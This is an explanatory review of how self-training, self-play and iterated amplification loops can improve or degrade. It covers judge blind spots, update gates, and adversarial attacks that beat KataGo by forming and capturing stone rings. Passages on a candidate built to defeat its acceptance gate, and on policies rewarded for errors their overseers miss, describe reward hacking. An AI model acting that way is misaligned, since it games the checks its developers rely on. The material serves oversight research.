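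To run the algorithm, a developer must know γ, R and a tolerance τ, the most by which a proposal's policy advantage can fall short of the best available. They must also be able to restart the environment from a chosen spread of states and run enough fresh trials to estimate A to within τ/3. The algorithm stops when the estimate falls below 2τ/3, so with high probability every update it makes has a true advantage of at least τ/3. It needs at most 72R²/τ² proposals, which is 7,200 when R is 1 and τ is 0.1. The improvement is an average over the chosen restart states. Kakade and Langford say that it is not possible in general to also improve performance from the environment's usual starting states at every update.

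The fresh trials matter most for self-training because they collect true rewards from the environment, which can show that a value estimate is wrong. If a language model's only reward is its own judge's score, the same proof shows only that the judge's score goes up. *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration Beyond the Tabular Case* (2025) extends guarantees of this type to approximate values, and part of its proof relies on estimates that never exceed the true values. So whether a judge scores the policy too high can matter as much as the size of its errors.

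Even a guarantee about the judge's score is hard to obtain for long answers. Trust-region methods, which limit how far each update moves the policy, descend from Kakade and Langford's result and are common in language-model training. But a language model usually earns a single undiscounted reward for a complete answer, so the discount factor γ is 1. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the older bound then divides by zero. Their replacement bound has a penalty of 2T(T−1)D² when the maximum reward is 1, where T is the length of the answer in tokens and D is the largest share of probability that the update moves between possible next tokens at any point. For answers of 1,000 tokens, D must stay below about 0.00007 to keep the penalty under 0.01.

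Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, calculated a classical error bound of 1,677 for 4,096 tokens and a KL divergence of at most 0.0001 per token, when the largest possible reward was 1. Their tighter bounds reduce this to 8.2 with a divergence of 0.01 over the whole answer, which still exceeds the range of the reward.

### When errors fade and when they grow

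A single line of arithmetic captures most of this:

next error = a × error + b.

Here a is how much of the inherited error survives the round, and b is the new error that the round adds. In approximate policy iteration, a is γ and b is 2γε/(1−γ). The table starts from an error of 0.10 and adds 0.02 each round.

| Round | a = 0.5 | a = 1 | a = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
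| 2 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Later | Settles at 0.04 | Rises by 0.02 a round | Rises faster and faster |

When a is below 1, the error settles at b/(1−a). This bound holds in the a = 0.5 column even though the judge never improves and lets in the same 0.02 of error every round. The error also recovers after a bad round. If b jumps to 0.10 once, the error rises from 0.04 to 0.12, then falls to 0.08, 0.06 and 0.05 over the next three rounds. The error can stay bounded even if a sometimes exceeds 1. If a alternates between 1.2 and 0.5, the error eventually alternates between 0.11 and 0.075, because every two rounds multiply an old error by 0.6.

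If a stays above 1, the error grows even when b is small. With b at zero and a at 1.2, an initial error of 0.001 passes 0.10 after 26 rounds. In the equation the error grows without limit, although a real error rate cannot exceed 100%.

Discounting keeps a below 1 in policy iteration. Self-training has no such built-in factor, so a depends on how many inherited errors the judge catches and the training removes, and it can be far above 1. For example, suppose a person combines the answers of ten copies of a model, and one bad answer spoils the result. If each copy independently fails 1% of the time, the combination fails almost 10% of the time.

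A proof that some quantity contracts does not show that the true error shrinks, because the two may be different. In Fu and colleagues' proof, the contracting quantity was the model's uncertainty about its own favourite answer. *Interventions in Closed-Loop Learning* (2026) models repeated self-revision as contraction plus noise, so that each revision changes the text less than the last until the changes reach a floor. By then, the text may have settled on a wrong answer. According to the paper, a single sequence of revisions also cannot by itself verify the contraction assumption.

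Different errors in the same loop can also have different values of a. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) analyses a loop that trains a small model only on corrections to the answers that a judge rejects, so wrong answers that the judge accepts are never corrected. Suppose the model is wrong 30% of the time, the judge accepts 40% of those errors, and each round halves the errors that the judge rejects. The true error rate then falls from 30% to 21%, then to 16.5%, and levels off at 12%. The rate of rejected errors falls from 18% to 9%, then to 4.5%, and approaches zero.

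They also ran the loop with a 7-billion-parameter model on grade-school mathematics. The error rate computed from the judge's verdicts stayed near 3% while the true rate ranged from 14% to 32%. This was a single run, and the training made the model worse, so the experiment demonstrates the blind spot but not the predicted floor. In a separate comparison without training, the same judge accepted 12% of the wrong answers from a model with half a billion parameters and 55% of those from one with 14 billion. If a policy's errors also become harder to spot as it improves during training, *a* will rise from round to round.

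### What an automatic gate cannot guarantee

In some loops, an automatic gate decides whether to keep each proposed update. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, ask whether such a gate could accept every update that raises true quality and reject all others. They treat the current system, the proposed system and the gate as programs. The gate takes the other two as input and must always finish with a yes or a no. True quality can depend on anything those two programs do, including behaviour that no finite test would reveal.

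Their Theorem 1 proves that no such gate exists. The proof uses a current system that scores 0 and a candidate that contains a copy of the gate's code. The candidate runs the gate on itself, then scores 0 if the gate accepts it and 1 if the gate rejects it, so the gate is wrong either way. Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result about computation, ensures that a program can refer to its own code like this.

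Moser and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem is close to a restatement of Rice's 1953 theorem that no program can decide any nontrivial property of what other programs compute. Scoring higher than a given system is such a property. Their proof adds an explicit candidate that defeats the gate, a formal counterpart of reward hacking. They also extend the result to a task that looks easier, in which the program only has to find one improvement whenever the list of proposals contains one, rather than classify every proposal. Every such program still fails for some source of proposals, even if it can read that source's code.

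A gate that flips coins cannot keep its chance of error at or below one third on every input. If it could, an ordinary program could simulate all the coin flips and choose the likelier verdict, which would give the perfect gate that Theorem 1 rules out. Hiding the gate's code makes the bad candidate harder to construct, but the candidate still exists. A proposer can also learn about the gate from its past decisions. The theorem does not cover a gate that consults a person, because a person is not a program of this kind.

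Meeting only half of the requirement is easy, because a gate can reject every update to avoid accepting bad ones, or accept every update to avoid missing good ones. A more useful compromise is to require a formal proof that each update is an improvement, as in Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a 2003 design for a program that rewrites itself. Such a gate never accepts a bad update, but it misses infinitely many real improvements.

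Theorem 3 restores both halves of the guarantee by limiting the search. The developer sets a time limit T for each test, a maximum number of proposals and a time limit for generating them. The program then runs every candidate for T steps and returns the first one whose measured score is higher than the current system's. It therefore returns only candidates with higher measured scores, and always returns one if the list contains any. The self-referring candidate no longer causes trouble, because it would have to run the entire search inside itself, which takes longer than T. However, the guarantee now applies to the measured score instead of true quality.

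Proposition 2 shows how far the measured score and the true score can diverge over several rounds. In the paper's example, there are six tasks. The measured score counts the tasks that the system solves within the time limit, and the true score counts those that it solves at all. After each update, the system solves one slow task faster but no longer solves another. The last column of the table, added here to the paper's example, counts the tasks on which the timed test gives the right verdict.

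| Round | Solved in time | Solved too slowly | Not solved | Measured score | True score | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 of 6 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 2 of 6 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 of 6 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 6 of 6 |

The gate accepts every update while the true score halves, with no self-reference or adversary involved. The judge never passes an unsolved task, and its accuracy on current outputs rises from 0% to 100%, but only because fewer slow solutions remain for it to misjudge. Rising accuracy on current outputs therefore does not guarantee improvement, even with a false-positive rate of zero. The gate compares two systems, so it can accept a worse one when the judge underrates the old system more than the new one. Retesting with a longer time limit would reveal the loss.

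These are worst-case results. Theorems 1 and 2 rule out any method that works for every possible candidate or source of proposals, and Proposition 2 constructs one unlucky chain of updates. They do not show that self-improvement fails in practice, or that nobody can build a useful gate for a narrower class of systems.

### Ten rounds at 95%

An argument by induction works only if every round preserves the property. Suppose each round has a 95% chance of preserving honesty, the rounds are independent, and honesty never returns once lost. After ten rounds, the chance that the system is still honest is 0.95^10, or about 60%. After fifty, it is about 8%. To be 95% sure that the system is still honest after ten rounds, a developer would need each round to have about a 99.5% chance of preserving honesty.

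Correlation between the rounds changes the figure. If all anyone knows is that each round, taken by itself, fails 5% of the time, the ten-round figure can be anywhere from 50% to 95%. It is 95% if the failures have a single cause, such as a blind spot in the judge that ruins every round in one run out of twenty and is absent from the rest. It is 50% if no two rounds ever fail in the same run, because the ten chances of 5% then add up. Rounds of self-training usually share a base model, a training method and often a judge, so the true figure probably lies above 60%. (If 95% is the chance of success given that every earlier round succeeded, the answer is 60% with or without independence.)

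Correlated errors do more harm when developers rely on several judges in the same round. If three judges are each wrong 5% of the time, independently, their majority is wrong only 0.7% of the time, which raises the chance of ten rounds without a wrong verdict from 60% to 93%. If they all fail on the same cases, the majority is still wrong 5% of the time. In *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, Lu (2026) proves a general version: if a check is right at least two thirds of the time on every input, the majority of N independent runs is wrong with probability at most e^(−N/18), which is below 0.4% for 101 runs. Lu notes that correlated calls to a judge are not independent in the way the proof requires. Models with similar training share failure modes, which is one reason to expect correlation. Rajput and colleagues write that reasoning that "looks right" to the model being judged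 also looks right to a similar judge.

Independent voting could offset the tenfold growth in errors in the earlier example of combined answers, but only if the initial error rate is low. Suppose three separate teams of ten copies answer the same question and the majority wins. An error rate of 0.1% per copy then becomes 0.03% for the vote, while a rate of 1% becomes 2.6%. If the process repeats, the first rate keeps falling and the second keeps rising.

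Setting limits on error probabilities in advance also avoids the need to assume independence. *SGM* (2025), which describes a "statistical Gödel machine", limits the probability of false acceptance in each test of an update, with the limits adding up to at most δ. The probability of any false acceptance over the whole run is then at most δ, because the probability that at least one of several events happens never exceeds the sum of their probabilities. With δ at 5%, the limits could be 2.5%, 1.25% and so on, halving each time. Later updates then need increasingly strong evidence, and the theorem does not guarantee that the system will accept any.

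*Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) expresses this tension as two conditions. Over infinitely many rounds, the false-acceptance rates must sum to a finite number, and the rates of accepting good updates must sum to infinity. The paper proves that some gates cannot satisfy both conditions and constructs others that can. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (2026) warns that strict control over any false acceptance can block useful updates. Its method, TRUST, aims to accept more of these updates while still controlling acceptance errors across rounds. TRUST gained an average of 24.84 percentage points across three sets of tasks and two language models, more than the methods it was compared with.

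These certificates cover only the measure that the tests use. For a better score to count as evidence of a better system in use, Lu therefore also requires fresh evaluations that compare the old and new systems on the same cases, and an independently justified allowance for the difference between the evaluation and real use.

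## Self-play in games and in language models

In a board game, the rules determine who won, so the standard for winning stays the same in every round of training. But the result comes only at the end of the game and does not show which moves mattered. During play, a program has to rely on a learned estimate of which side is winning. The result also depends on the opponent, which in self-play is a copy of the policy. Both the estimate and the opponent change every round, and neither is certain to improve.

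### How AlphaZero improves its policy

AlphaZero's neural network has two outputs. The policy head gives each legal move a probability, and the value head estimates the chance of winning from the current position. Before each move, the program runs a tree search. It repeatedly extends a promising line of play, uses the value head to score the position it reaches, and explores the better-looking moves more often. According to *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026), the search supplies better targets for the policy head, and the results of the games supply the targets for the value head. The updated network then plays the next round of games.

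This is a form of policy iteration, so the policy improvement theorem applies if the values are exact. But the value head learns from games between copies of the current program, so it estimates who would win if both sides kept playing as they do now. If both copies overlook the same threat, neither carries it out, and the result of the game makes the position look safe.

The search can also fail even when every value is correct. *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel* (Danihelka, Guez and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with three possible moves, worth 0, 0 and 1. The policy gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so a move sampled from the policy is worth 0.2 on average. A search that tries the two most probable moves and plays the better one gets 0, because it never tries the third. Training on that search would make the policy worse. AlphaZero adds random noise to the probabilities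 so that the search may try other moves, but the noise can also make an optimal policy worse.

Their repair still tries only a few moves but chooses them at random in a particular way. The program adds a random number g(a), drawn from a Gumbel distribution, to the log-probability of each move a. The move with the highest total is then an exact sample from the policy, and the top n moves are n samples without repeats. After trying those n moves, the program plays the one with the highest

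g(a) + log π(a) + σ(q(a)),

where q(a) is the value of the move and σ is any increasing function. Without the last term, the program would simply play a sample from the policy. Adding the term can change the choice only to a move with at least the same value, so the average cannot fall. In the example, the winning move is among the two that the program tries about 49% of the time, and the average value lies between 0.2 and 0.49, depending on how much weight σ gives to the values.

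A similar idea fixes the training targets. The program assigns each untried move the policy's average value, which is 0.2 here. If it tries only the two worthless moves, their probabilities fall and the untried winning move's probability rises.

The repair matters most when the search uses few simulations. On a 9×9 Go board, MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that also learns the rules, failed to learn with 16 or fewer simulations per move. The repaired version learned reliably with two simulations per move. With 400 simulations per move on the full board, the repaired version was at least as good as the original, which was already excellent.

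Both proofs require correct values, but in practice the value head only approximates them. In *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement*, Oren, Vadocz and colleagues (2026) therefore reduce the influence of uncertain estimates. They multiply each move's estimated advantage over the policy's average by τ²/(τ² + s²), where s² is the variance of the estimate's error and τ² is how much they expect true advantages to vary. When the two are equal, an estimated advantage of 0.3 counts as 0.15. This improved aggregate performance in experiments that included the repaired AlphaZero on 9×9 Go and chess. But the derivation assumes that errors average to zero, so the method does not protect against a value head that always errs in the same direction on some kind of position.

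Such errors can persist in positions that self-play rarely reaches. AlphaZero starts every training game from the opening position, so it gets little practice with unusual positions deep in the game. Go-Exploit, a variant that starts some games from stored positions, learned more efficiently and played better than AlphaZero in Connect Four and 9×9 Go, according to *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero* (2026).

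### Winning every round without getting better

In rock-paper-scissors, paper beats rock, scissors beats paper, and rock beats scissors. A program that trains each round to beat its previous version will succeed every time, but return to its original move after three rounds. Every game is scored correctly, but a win over the previous version doesn't show that the program has improved.

A game is transitive if, whenever A beats B and B beats C, A also beats C. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) explains that self-play produces stronger and stronger agents if the game is approximately transitive. In a game with cycles, it is unclear which opponents the agents should get stronger against.

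The usual remedy is to keep a population of past policies and train against a mixture of them. A method called PSRO finds the best mixture within the population, trains a new policy to beat it, adds that policy to the population and repeats. In rock-paper-scissors, if the population starts with only rock, PSRO adds paper. The best mixture is then all paper, so it adds scissors. The best mixture now plays each option a third of the time, and the process stops because no new policy can beat it. Such a mixture is a Nash equilibrium. In a symmetric two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, no opponent can do better than break even against it on average.

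In a finite game, this process eventually reaches an equilibrium if each new policy is an exact best response, though it may need an enormous number of policies to get there. The guarantee applies only to the mixture of policies. In the example, the newest policy is scissors, which always loses to rock. Fictitious play, an older method, trains against the average of everything the opponent has done so far. There too, the average converges to an equilibrium, but the latest policy may keep cycling.

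Approximate best responses weaken the guarantee, because training may fail to beat the mixture even when a winning policy exists. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that in a two-player game, PSRO and league training, another population method, generally produced policies that were harder to exploit than one trained for a single player. But a new opponent trained against each frozen policy eventually won more than half of its games, so none of the policies was close to an equilibrium.

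### Attacks on superhuman Go programs

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) cite an earlier argument that real games become more transitive as players' skill increases, which suggests that high-level Go might be safe from cycles. They tested this on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, which trains in much the same way as AlphaZero.

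Researchers trained an attacker by having it play thousands of games against frozen copies of KataGo. The attacker learned only from its own moves, and its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It first played early versions of KataGo, then faced later versions and longer searches as it started to win. The first attacker won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, and its training used 0.13% as much compute as KataGo's.

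After they blocked this trick with a fixed rule, the same procedure found a more serious weakness. The new attacker gets KataGo to form a large ring of connected stones and then captures it. The attacker won 95.7% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions (or "visits") per move, far more than superhuman play requires, and still won 72% at 10 million visits. Training the attacker took less than 14% of the compute used to train KataGo.

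The attacker is a poor Go player that loses to amateurs, yet it beats KataGo, a superhuman Go program. Since KataGo beats amateurs, the three form a cycle. KataGo's value estimate is accurate in ordinary play but not under optimization, when an opponent deliberately seeks out its errors.

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began to repair the weakness by starting a small share of self-play games, at first 0.08%, from positions with such rings. The repaired program defended well against the original attacker. For *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained new attackers against it, which still won. They also tested two other defences.

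One defence was iterated adversarial training. In each of nine rounds, the researchers trained the defender against the latest attacker and then trained the attacker against the improved defender. Games against the attacker made up 18% of the defender's training, and the rest was ordinary self-play to preserve its general skill. The other defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board through small local patches, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly.

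| Program under attack | Attacker | Visits per move by the program | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | Original ring attack | 10,000,000 | 72% |
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on ring positions | Updated ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on ring positions | New attack without a ring | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024, with further positions added | Larger ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
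| Defender after nine rounds | Attacker from the ninth round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Defender after nine rounds | Fresh attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Defender after nine rounds | Fresh attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Adapted ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

The repairs did help. The fresh attacker became almost harmless when the nine-round defender searched longer, whereas the original attack had generalized quickly to longer searches. *Beyond the Board*, an account of the same research, adds that the updated attack's success rate against the December 2023 network dropped from 65% to 27% at 65,536 visits. But the fresh attacker used less than 5% of the defender's compute, and most of the successful attacks were new versions of the ring. To a human player, these versions differ only slightly and are about equally easy to defend against.

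With at least 16 visits, each defender typically beat the attacker it had trained against and all the earlier ones, so the nine rounds did not go in circles as in rock-paper-scissors. As with fixed-set accuracy, testing the final defender only on those attackers would have shown an excellent record, even though the next attacker beat it in 42% of their games. More rounds might eventually cover enough attacks, but training the attackers to find them took 18 times as much compute as training the defenders.

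The result with the vision transformer suggests that the type of network is probably not the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play itself, because an opponent that has the same strength and evaluates positions the same way gives the program little reason to explore. They do not rule out a more general limitation of deep learning, and they suggest population methods such as PSRO as a possible solution.

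The weakness has not clearly gone away since. In August 2026, Ke Jie, the Chinese champion who lost to AlphaGo in 2017, said in a livestream that people can now beat the strongest programs by deliberately playing moves that look foolish, even after giving the program a nine-stone head start. His remarks, reported by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), describe the method but are not a controlled test. The KataGo project released its first official version with support for transformers on 29 July 2026 and plans to use them for self-play. The transformers play better than its older networks, but the earlier transformer's 78% loss rate is a reason to doubt that switching to them will fix the problem on its own.

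*'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* (강, 2026) reported that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, won a match against KataGo 2–1 that July. According to the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报, in *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), Shin had a two-stone head start, KataGo had only 20 seconds per move, and Shin won the second game by carefully protecting his early lead. The match tested KataGo's ordinary playing strength under a handicap, not its resistance to attacks.

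### SPIN and the limit set by its data

SPIN avoids a moving judge by fixing the winner in advance. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, start with a collection of prompts and human-written answers. In each round, the current policy π_t writes its own answer y′ to each prompt, and the method treats the human answer y as better. The new policy π then minimizes the average of

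ℓ(λ log(π(y)/π_t(y)) − λ log(π(y′)/π_t(y′))),

where λ controls the size of the update and ℓ is a loss that falls as the human answer gains on the policy's. With their choice of ℓ, this is the DPO loss with the human answer as the winner of every pair. The opponent is the previous version of the model, and it gets better over time, but the judge never changes.

Their Theorem 5.2, on where the process can stop, assumes that ℓ is convex and decreasing, with a negative slope at zero, and that some setting of the model exactly reproduces the distribution of human answers. If the policy already matches that distribution, leaving it unchanged is optimal for every λ. Otherwise, leaving it unchanged is not optimal for at least one λ.

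The first half follows from symmetry. When y and y′ come from the same distribution, the expression inside ℓ averages zero for any new policy. The average of a convex function is at least its value at the average, so no policy has a loss below ℓ(0), the loss of the current policy. For the second half, moving the policy towards the human distribution makes the expression positive on average, and with a small enough λ this brings the loss below ℓ(0).

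The theorem does not require the judge to improve, because it is about imitating human answers rather than about true quality. The rule that the human answer is better becomes less accurate as the policy catches up. Once the policy's answers have the same distribution as the human ones, a human answer is no more likely to be the better of the two, but by then the policy has nothing left to learn from the loop.

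A second theorem gives the exact update when training finds the global minimum:

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y) × (p_data(y)/π_t(y))^(1/λ),

where p_data is the distribution of human answers. Suppose that people give the right answer to a question 80% of the time and the policy gives it 50% of the time. With λ = 2, the policy's share rises to 67%, then 74%, then 77%, and approaches 80%. A policy that started at 90% would fall to 86% and then 83%, since the method also trains away any advantage over the human data.

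The same formula shows that the loop may never reach the stopping point identified by the theorem. Each round multiplies the policy's distance from the human data, measured in log-odds, by 1 − 1/λ, so the distance shrinks only if λ is greater than one half. With λ = 0.4, the policy in the example would swing from 50% to 97% and then to 15%. Chen and colleagues conclude that the process naturally converges, but in this idealized setting it does so only if λ is large enough. Real training stops before it reaches the exact minimum, so it need not swing this way.

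Their experiment used a 7-billion-parameter model and 50,000 prompts that the model had already trained on. Over four rounds, its average score on six standard tests rose from 58.14 to 63.16. The first round added 2.66 points, the second 1.32, and the last two together about 1.0. Training longer within the first round did not match the gain from starting a second, so regenerating the opponent's answers mattered. After two rounds, the model scored higher on average than a version trained by DPO on about 62,000 comparisons judged by GPT-4.

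The target answers in this experiment came from UltraChat, a collection of dialogues generated with OpenAI's models rather than written by people. The theorem still applies, because it holds for any fixed distribution, but the limit here was the quality of another model's text.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed target caps performance and suggest a target that changes over time to get past that limit. Someone or something would then have to decide which new answers are better than the old ones, so the loop would again depend on a judge that improves as the policy does.

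## Iterated amplification: whether the assisted overseer stays ahead of the model

SPIN's policy cannot become better than the text it imitates. Iterated amplification also trains by imitation, but its policy imitates answers from an assisted overseer, a person working with several copies of the current policy. Those answers can therefore improve as the policy does. Christiano and colleagues say the key assumption is that this team performs better than one copy alone.

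### One cycle of amplification

Suppose a person is asked which of two transit designs is better. The person asks one copy of the policy which design would serve more people, another what each would cost, and a third what might go wrong. They read the replies, weigh the considerations, and write a final answer. The policy is then trained to produce that answer directly from the original question. In the next cycle, copies of the updated policy answer the subquestions.

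Nobody could answer enough questions this way, so a second model learns to imitate the person. It only has to pick subquestions and combine the replies, which should take far less data than learning the whole task. The second model then works with copies of the policy to produce the training answers. The person keeps answering some questions throughout, because the second model has to learn how they would react to the policy's latest replies.

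At first the policy answers at random, so it can learn only what the person can answer alone. Its answers to those simple questions then help the person answer slightly harder ones, which the policy learns next. If all goes well, the policy comes to approximate an enormous team of copies of the person. It doesn't have to work the way the team does, because training discards the subquestions and leaves the policy free to find shortcuts.

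### What the induction needs

The argument that this can go on for many rounds has three premises:

- The team answers better than the policy alone.
- Training passes most of that advantage on to the policy.
- Neither the teamwork nor the training destroys the intended behaviour, such as honesty.

In this scheme, the team's advantage over the policy plays the role of the improving judge. Suppose the policy answers 60% of questions correctly, the team answers 70%, and training brings the policy to 67%. In the next round, the team has to beat 67%. It may well succeed, since its members have improved, but its success in the first round doesn't guarantee this. Progress stops once training loses as much accuracy as teamwork adds. Song and colleagues' inequality for self-improvement has the same form, with the generation-verification gap in place of the team's advantage.

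Christiano and colleagues expect the advantage to last because even a small one is enough. If ten copies of the policy together do only 10% better than one, the policy still has something to learn. The copies can also work one after another, which suits tasks that people cannot easily divide up, and they have no careers or rivalries to manage. These are reasons to expect the answers to improve, but not necessarily to expect them to be honest.

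### Five tasks with known answers

The 2018 experiments used a short program in place of the person. Each of the five tasks gave the policy a large set of facts and asked about them:

- where an item ends up after up to 63 repetitions of the same shuffle of 64 items
- the value of a variable in a chain of 64 assignments
- the sum of a function over all inputs that match a pattern
- the distance between two points in a network of 64 points and 128 one-way links
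- which label belongs to the group that contains a given point

The program could split every question. To find an item's position after 40 shuffles, it split the question into where the item would be after 20 shuffles and where an item in that position would be after 20 more. The program could look up single facts, such as the result of one shuffle, but the policy was never trained on correct answers to the hard questions.

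The policy learned all five tasks almost as quickly as a model trained directly on the correct answers. Direct training took tens of millions of examples, whereas amplification called the splitting program between 6,000 and 24,000 times per task. Amplification needed about twice as much computation per question.

Christiano and colleagues also tracked the accuracy of the team and the policy separately on the shuffling task. The team was always more accurate than the policy on questions of the same difficulty, as the induction requires. But the team's accuracy on questions that needed one more split was slightly lower than the policy's accuracy on the simpler questions, because every split needs several correct subanswers. On this task, each doubling of the number of shuffles needs two subanswers, so *a* is about 2 in the earlier recursion. If training independently adds a 0.1% chance of error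 at each of the five levels of difficulty, the policy is wrong about 3% of the time at the top level. If it adds 1% per level, the policy is wrong 27% of the time.

These experiments show that the loop can be stable when nobody supplies the final answers. As Christiano and colleagues acknowledge, they do not test whether people can split up real problems, because the program already contained a correct method for each task. The policy also imitated the team instead of maximizing a reward derived from it, so training did not optimize against the team's judgment. The training questions already covered every subquestion the program would ask, and a developer would otherwise have to arrange that coverage.

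### Summarizing books in pieces

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, tried a version of the idea with people and a much messier task. A fixed program cut each book into about 200 passages. A model from the GPT-3 family summarized the passages, then summarized groups of 10 to 13 summaries, and continued until one summary remained. At each level, people wrote sample summaries or compared pairs of the model's summaries, and the model trained on these samples and comparisons.

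The people giving feedback on the upper levels read only the summaries from the level below. This saved a lot of work, because reading and summarizing a whole book took more than 13 hours, over 50 times as long as one of the smaller tasks.

For the final test, two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020 and rated its summaries out of seven. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries got a six, and just over 15% got a five. On average, the model's summaries were much worse than those written by people. Whole-book summaries also scored lower than summaries at any single level, because they contained the mistakes from every level.

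Training on all levels of the process did no better than training on the first group of passages and their combined summary. The last model trained on all levels was noticeably worse than the one before it, and Wu and colleagues could not explain why. One explanation they suggested involves the human judges, who agreed with each other less often when the lower-level summaries in front of them were less coherent. A weak policy can therefore weaken the assisted overseer, whose feedback then trains the next policy.

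Wu and colleagues did not complete a full cycle. They never trained a model to summarize a whole book in one step, so they did not measure how much of the team's advantage such a model would keep.

### Judges who see one step each

The research organisation Ought (2020) tested whether people could evaluate an argument if each saw only a small part of it. An expert read a film review and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert supported the claim with subclaims and quotations, and a second expert added quotations against it. Each participant judged one step, such as whether a quotation supported a subclaim. If the combined judgments rejected any step, the claim counted as false.

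Participants made 2,722 judgments on 49 of these arguments. Their accuracy was 55% when they saw only the claim, 65% when they also saw quotations, and 69% when they saw subclaims as well. In the last condition, the method accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and only one of the 25 false ones.

However, Ought chose the rules for combining judgments after seeing the results. With another plausible rule, accuracy in the last condition fell to 59%. Participants disagreed widely about the same step, and the results do not show that adding subclaims helped. Because the arguments were so small, the experiment is weak evidence either way about the deep trees of questions that amplification would need.

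### Missing context and inherited errors

Both experiments support the objection that some tasks do not split into parts that people can handle separately. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for a character's hand. The chapter makes clear that this is an invitation to dance, but the model saw only the passage and reported a marriage proposal. In Ought's experiment, quotations from a review that described a group of activists as "kids" and "brats" made a false claim that they were in high school look plausible. Details elsewhere in the review showed that they were older, but no short quotation did.

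Splitting the task better would fix some of these cases. Wu and colleagues' program always cut the text the same way, whereas a person in Christiano and colleagues' scheme can ask a follow-up question about anything unclear. Follow-up questions help less when the evidence consists of many details that each look trivial, such as signs of slowly growing resentment between two characters, because someone reading a single passage wouldn't know to mention them.

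Hubinger (2020) identifies a related limit in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*. If a hard problem needs a flash of insight that a tree of people asking each other questions cannot reproduce, a policy that imitates the tree will not solve it either. The policy is free to find shortcuts, but this only partly answers the objection, because the people in the tree must first produce good answers for it to learn from.

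Experiments with language models have had mixed results. EleutherAI found that GPT-3 could do some arithmetic tasks only when they were broken into pieces. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* reports that splitting questions gave good accuracy and written reasoning that better reflected why the model gave its answer, which would help an overseer who has to rely on that reasoning. But in J-Zero, answers assembled from subanswers lost to direct answers in the early rounds.

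Errors in subanswers are a separate problem that adding overseers may not solve. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) proves that when each judge in a stack sees only the text that the previous one passed on, no later judge can recover a distinction that an earlier one lost. For example, if a passage summary leaves out the murder weapon, nobody who reads only summaries can tell that it is missing.

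The proof no longer applies if later judges can see more than that text. Wu and colleagues suggest letting people consult the book when the summaries are confusing or contradict each other, which their models' short context windows made difficult at the time. In amplification, the person can also ask several copies of the model the same subquestion, but this helps only to the extent that the copies make different mistakes.

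### Whether the team beats the AI alone

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's safety strategy, uses the term "amplified oversight" for using AI to help people supervise AI. It starts from the ideal that overseers know everything the AI "knew" when it produced an output, and that their endorsement of the output is always correct. A team of overseers can beat the policy on average and still fall far short of this ideal.

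Even a higher average is hard to achieve once the AI is better than the person at the task. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Human-AI Complementarity*. People and an AI model rated 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini as accurate or inaccurate. The AI was right 87.7% of the time and a majority vote of people 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, it was right only 60.5% of the time, and people did better. Handing those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. When the people could also see the AI's search results and the evidence it had selected, overall accuracy rose to 91.3%.

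When raters also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, they followed the AI too often when it was wrong. After they had more practice, the evidence no longer made a significant difference, and showing them the AI's full output with its verdict and confidence made them less accurate.

This arrangement also limits accuracy, because about 125 of the AI's errors were on sentences where it was confident, and people never reviewed those. Even perfect judgment on the other 280 would have raised accuracy only to 93.5%. A policy trained against this team would be rewarded for the kind of errors that the AI rates with confidence.

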